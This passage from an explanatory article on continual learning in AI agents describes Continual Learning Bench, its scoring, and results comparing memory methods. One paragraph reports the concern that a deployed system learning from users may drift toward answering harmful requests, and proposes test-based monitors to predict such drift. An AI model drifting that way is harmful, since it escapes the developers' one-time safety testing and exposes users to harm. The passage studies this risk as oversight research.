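|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | The text in the model's context window, which is its current input | Until the session ends | A long conversation |
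| Storage-based | Notes or files outside the model | Across sessions | The memory of a chatbot |
| Parameter-based | The weights or other parts of the system | Across sessions | Further training after release |

A system can learn both by updating its weights and by using context or saved notes. Most work on Permuted MNIST concerns the weights alone, though Wang and colleagues' transformer also received recent labelled images as input. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test that gives an agent five successive levels of each task, describes a system after n steps by its weights θₙ and its saved state sₙ. When an agent learns only through context or notes, its weights stay the same (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ) and only the state changes.

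An agent with fixed weights can't suffer catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, but it may still lose information or fail to use it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how retrieval gets worse as outdated and low-quality notes build up. The agent therefore has to choose what to delete, much as a small network can retain only some of the permutations it learns.

Not everyone counts all three levels as continual learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* excludes a fixed model that only uses its current context, because nothing in the system changes permanently. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes, by any mechanism. A test based on this broader definition can directly compare the use of notes with weight updates, but a good score won't show that a network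 can update its weights without forgetting.

Pacchiardi and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens after a model is released. Developers usually test a model once and assume the results will continue to apply. A system that learns from its users may become better at one job and worse at another, or gradually become more willing to answer harmful requests. Two copies may also develop differently because they learn from different users.

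Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting systems that keep learning through long simulated interactions, pausing the learning at intervals to test both abilities and behaviour. This resembles adding rows to the accuracy matrix, except that the tests also cover things nobody trained the system to do. The results would help train monitors that predict how a system will develop. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour, which would make long-range prediction impossible. The simulations could also miss a harmful pattern that appears only after certain experiences. Nobody yet knows how serious these problems are in practice.

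### A test with something to learn

Many tests of memory ask a model to recall a fact from a long conversation. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on evaluating continual learning, Asawa (2026) argues that this does not show that experience has improved later performance. Putting existing test questions in a row is not enough either. Solving one problem from a mathematics competition may not help with the next, so a system that doesn't improve may have had nothing to learn.

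Asawa sets three conditions for a useful sequence of problems. The system must start well below the best possible score, with a gap that more training beforehand would not close. The problems must share some hidden structure. The system must also receive information, such as error messages or scores, that lets it discover that structure. Permuted MNIST offers plenty of room for improvement and clear feedback within each task, but little shared structure that ordinary networks can use from one permutation to the next.

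Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six tasks to meet these conditions, with two or three experts checking each one. In their terms, a task is a whole sequence of problems. In the database task, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in an unfamiliar database. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. Its score is

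score = 1 − queries used / 15

for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that remembers how the database works needs fewer queries. After question 20 the database changes. For example, a new column holds the current prices while the old one remains in place, so an agent that trusts its earlier knowledge may give wrong answers.

To separate learning from initial ability, the researchers run each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh on every problem. They then calculate

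normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (best possible score − average score without)

Anthropic's agent program Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 on the database questions with experience and 0.205 without. Its gain was therefore 0.346 / 0.795, or about 44 per cent of the possible improvement. A stronger model that scored 0.6 in both runs would have a higher score but a gain of zero.

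The following table compares three ways of using the same model, Sonnet 4.6. One keeps the full history in the context, one lets the model maintain a page of notes, and the third is Claude Code, which keeps a single conversation and compresses it as it grows. The normalised gains, in per cent, follow from the totals that Asawa and colleagues give for each task:

| Task | Problems | What there is to learn | Full history | Notes | Claude Code |
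|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, including silent ones | 24 | 23 | 35 |
| Fixing software | 19 | Where things are in two code collections | 23 | 8 | 6 |
| Disease studies | 20 | How patient traits affect survival | 7 | 16 | −13 |
| Database | 40 | Table layout and data formats | 25 | 11 | 44 |
| Poker | 120 | Three opponents' fixed strategies | 3 | −25 | 7 |
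| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and effects of price | 71 | 75 | 65 |
| **Average** | | | **25** | **18** | **24** |

The system that kept the full history had the highest average gain of the 12 in the study, 25.4 per cent. Nearly half of that average came from the sales forecasts, and the other five tasks averaged 16 per cent. The ranking also changed from task to task, so the average is a poor guide to which system would suit a particular job.

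Experience sometimes made results worse. In poker, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it treated every hand separately, but only 115 when it kept notes. The opponent changes four times in 120 hands, and two earlier opponents return. Notes about one opponent may have led to bad decisions against the next, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

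The sales task gives a clearer example of an agent failing to combine old and new evidence. After one round, the agent concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, and forecast constant sales of about 228 a year. After the next round, it concluded the opposite and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. In the disease studies, an agent had relevant information in its notes from earlier studies but dismissed it as belonging to a different study, and gave the same survival estimates for 28 of the 36 patient groups.

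Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, support this only in part:

| Method with GPT-5.4 | Normalised gain | Cost of one run through all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Mem0 (extracts and retrieves memories automatically) | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| ACE (updates a playbook after each problem) | 8.6% | $62.8 |
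| Notes | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Mem0 matched the full history in both gain and cost. Its final score was lower, but the margins of error overlap. Those margins also understate the uncertainty about the gains, because the researchers measured each system's performance without experience only once per task. They ran each system five times with experience, except for one that they generally ran once. The study is good evidence that elaborate memory can be worse than none, but weaker evidence about how the best systems rank.

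These were leading models in the spring of 2026, and newer ones have since done better. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable outperformed systems based on Sonnet and the larger Opus.

### What a rising score may conceal

A language model may have already learned the material in a test during its training. This can't happen with a newly drawn permutation, although the model may have been trained on the digits. Asawa and colleagues reduced the risk by using a fictional disease, a fictional furniture shop and obscure column names. But the software task uses public code that may have been in the models' training data. Subtracting the score a model gets without experience keeps this earlier learning from being counted, but the model still has less left to learn.

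A system can also keep everything in a long context instead of making any lasting change. The longest sequence in the benchmark has 120 problems, and Asawa acknowledges in the talk that the tests may be too short to reveal the limits of this approach. None of the 12 systems changed its weights, so the study doesn't show whether changing them would help. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared all three kinds of update and found that compressing the context saved resources but did little to help systems learn new tasks.

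Even a real improvement may not come from learning alone, because an agent with a long history also has more text to process and may spend more computation on each answer. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers must separate these effects from learning. It also requires that a gain survive delay and interference, that the agent can revise what it learned when the world changes, and that the benefit extend beyond the episodes it remembers. A higher score on the next problem is not enough to establish any of this.

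Asawa and colleagues tried to separate two of these abilities by treating the gain on the first problem after each change as retention, because the agent has only old experience to rely on, and the gain on the other problems as plasticity. By this measure, some systems retained almost nothing across changes. But the retention measure is based on very few problems. In the database task, it uses only two of the 40, and one of those is the very first problem, when the agent has no experience yet.

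Newer tests build such distinctions into their design. *AGENTCL* compares task sequences designed so that agents can reuse parts of earlier solutions with sequences that may not allow this. If an agent improves equally on both, reuse is probably not the reason. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) separates corrections that an agent makes during a task, information it keeps from earlier tasks, and what it learns from feedback afterwards. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses changing sequences of tasks to test agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools.

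Because of the cost, Asawa and colleagues tested only some combinations of model and memory system. Five runs of the ACE system through all six tasks cost about $314, whereas plain training on 20 permutations took Lopez-Paz and Ranzato only seconds. The Dagstuhl participants want benchmarks to move beyond synthetic sequences, but they also suggest shorter sequences and synthetic data as cheaper substitutes for full evaluations.
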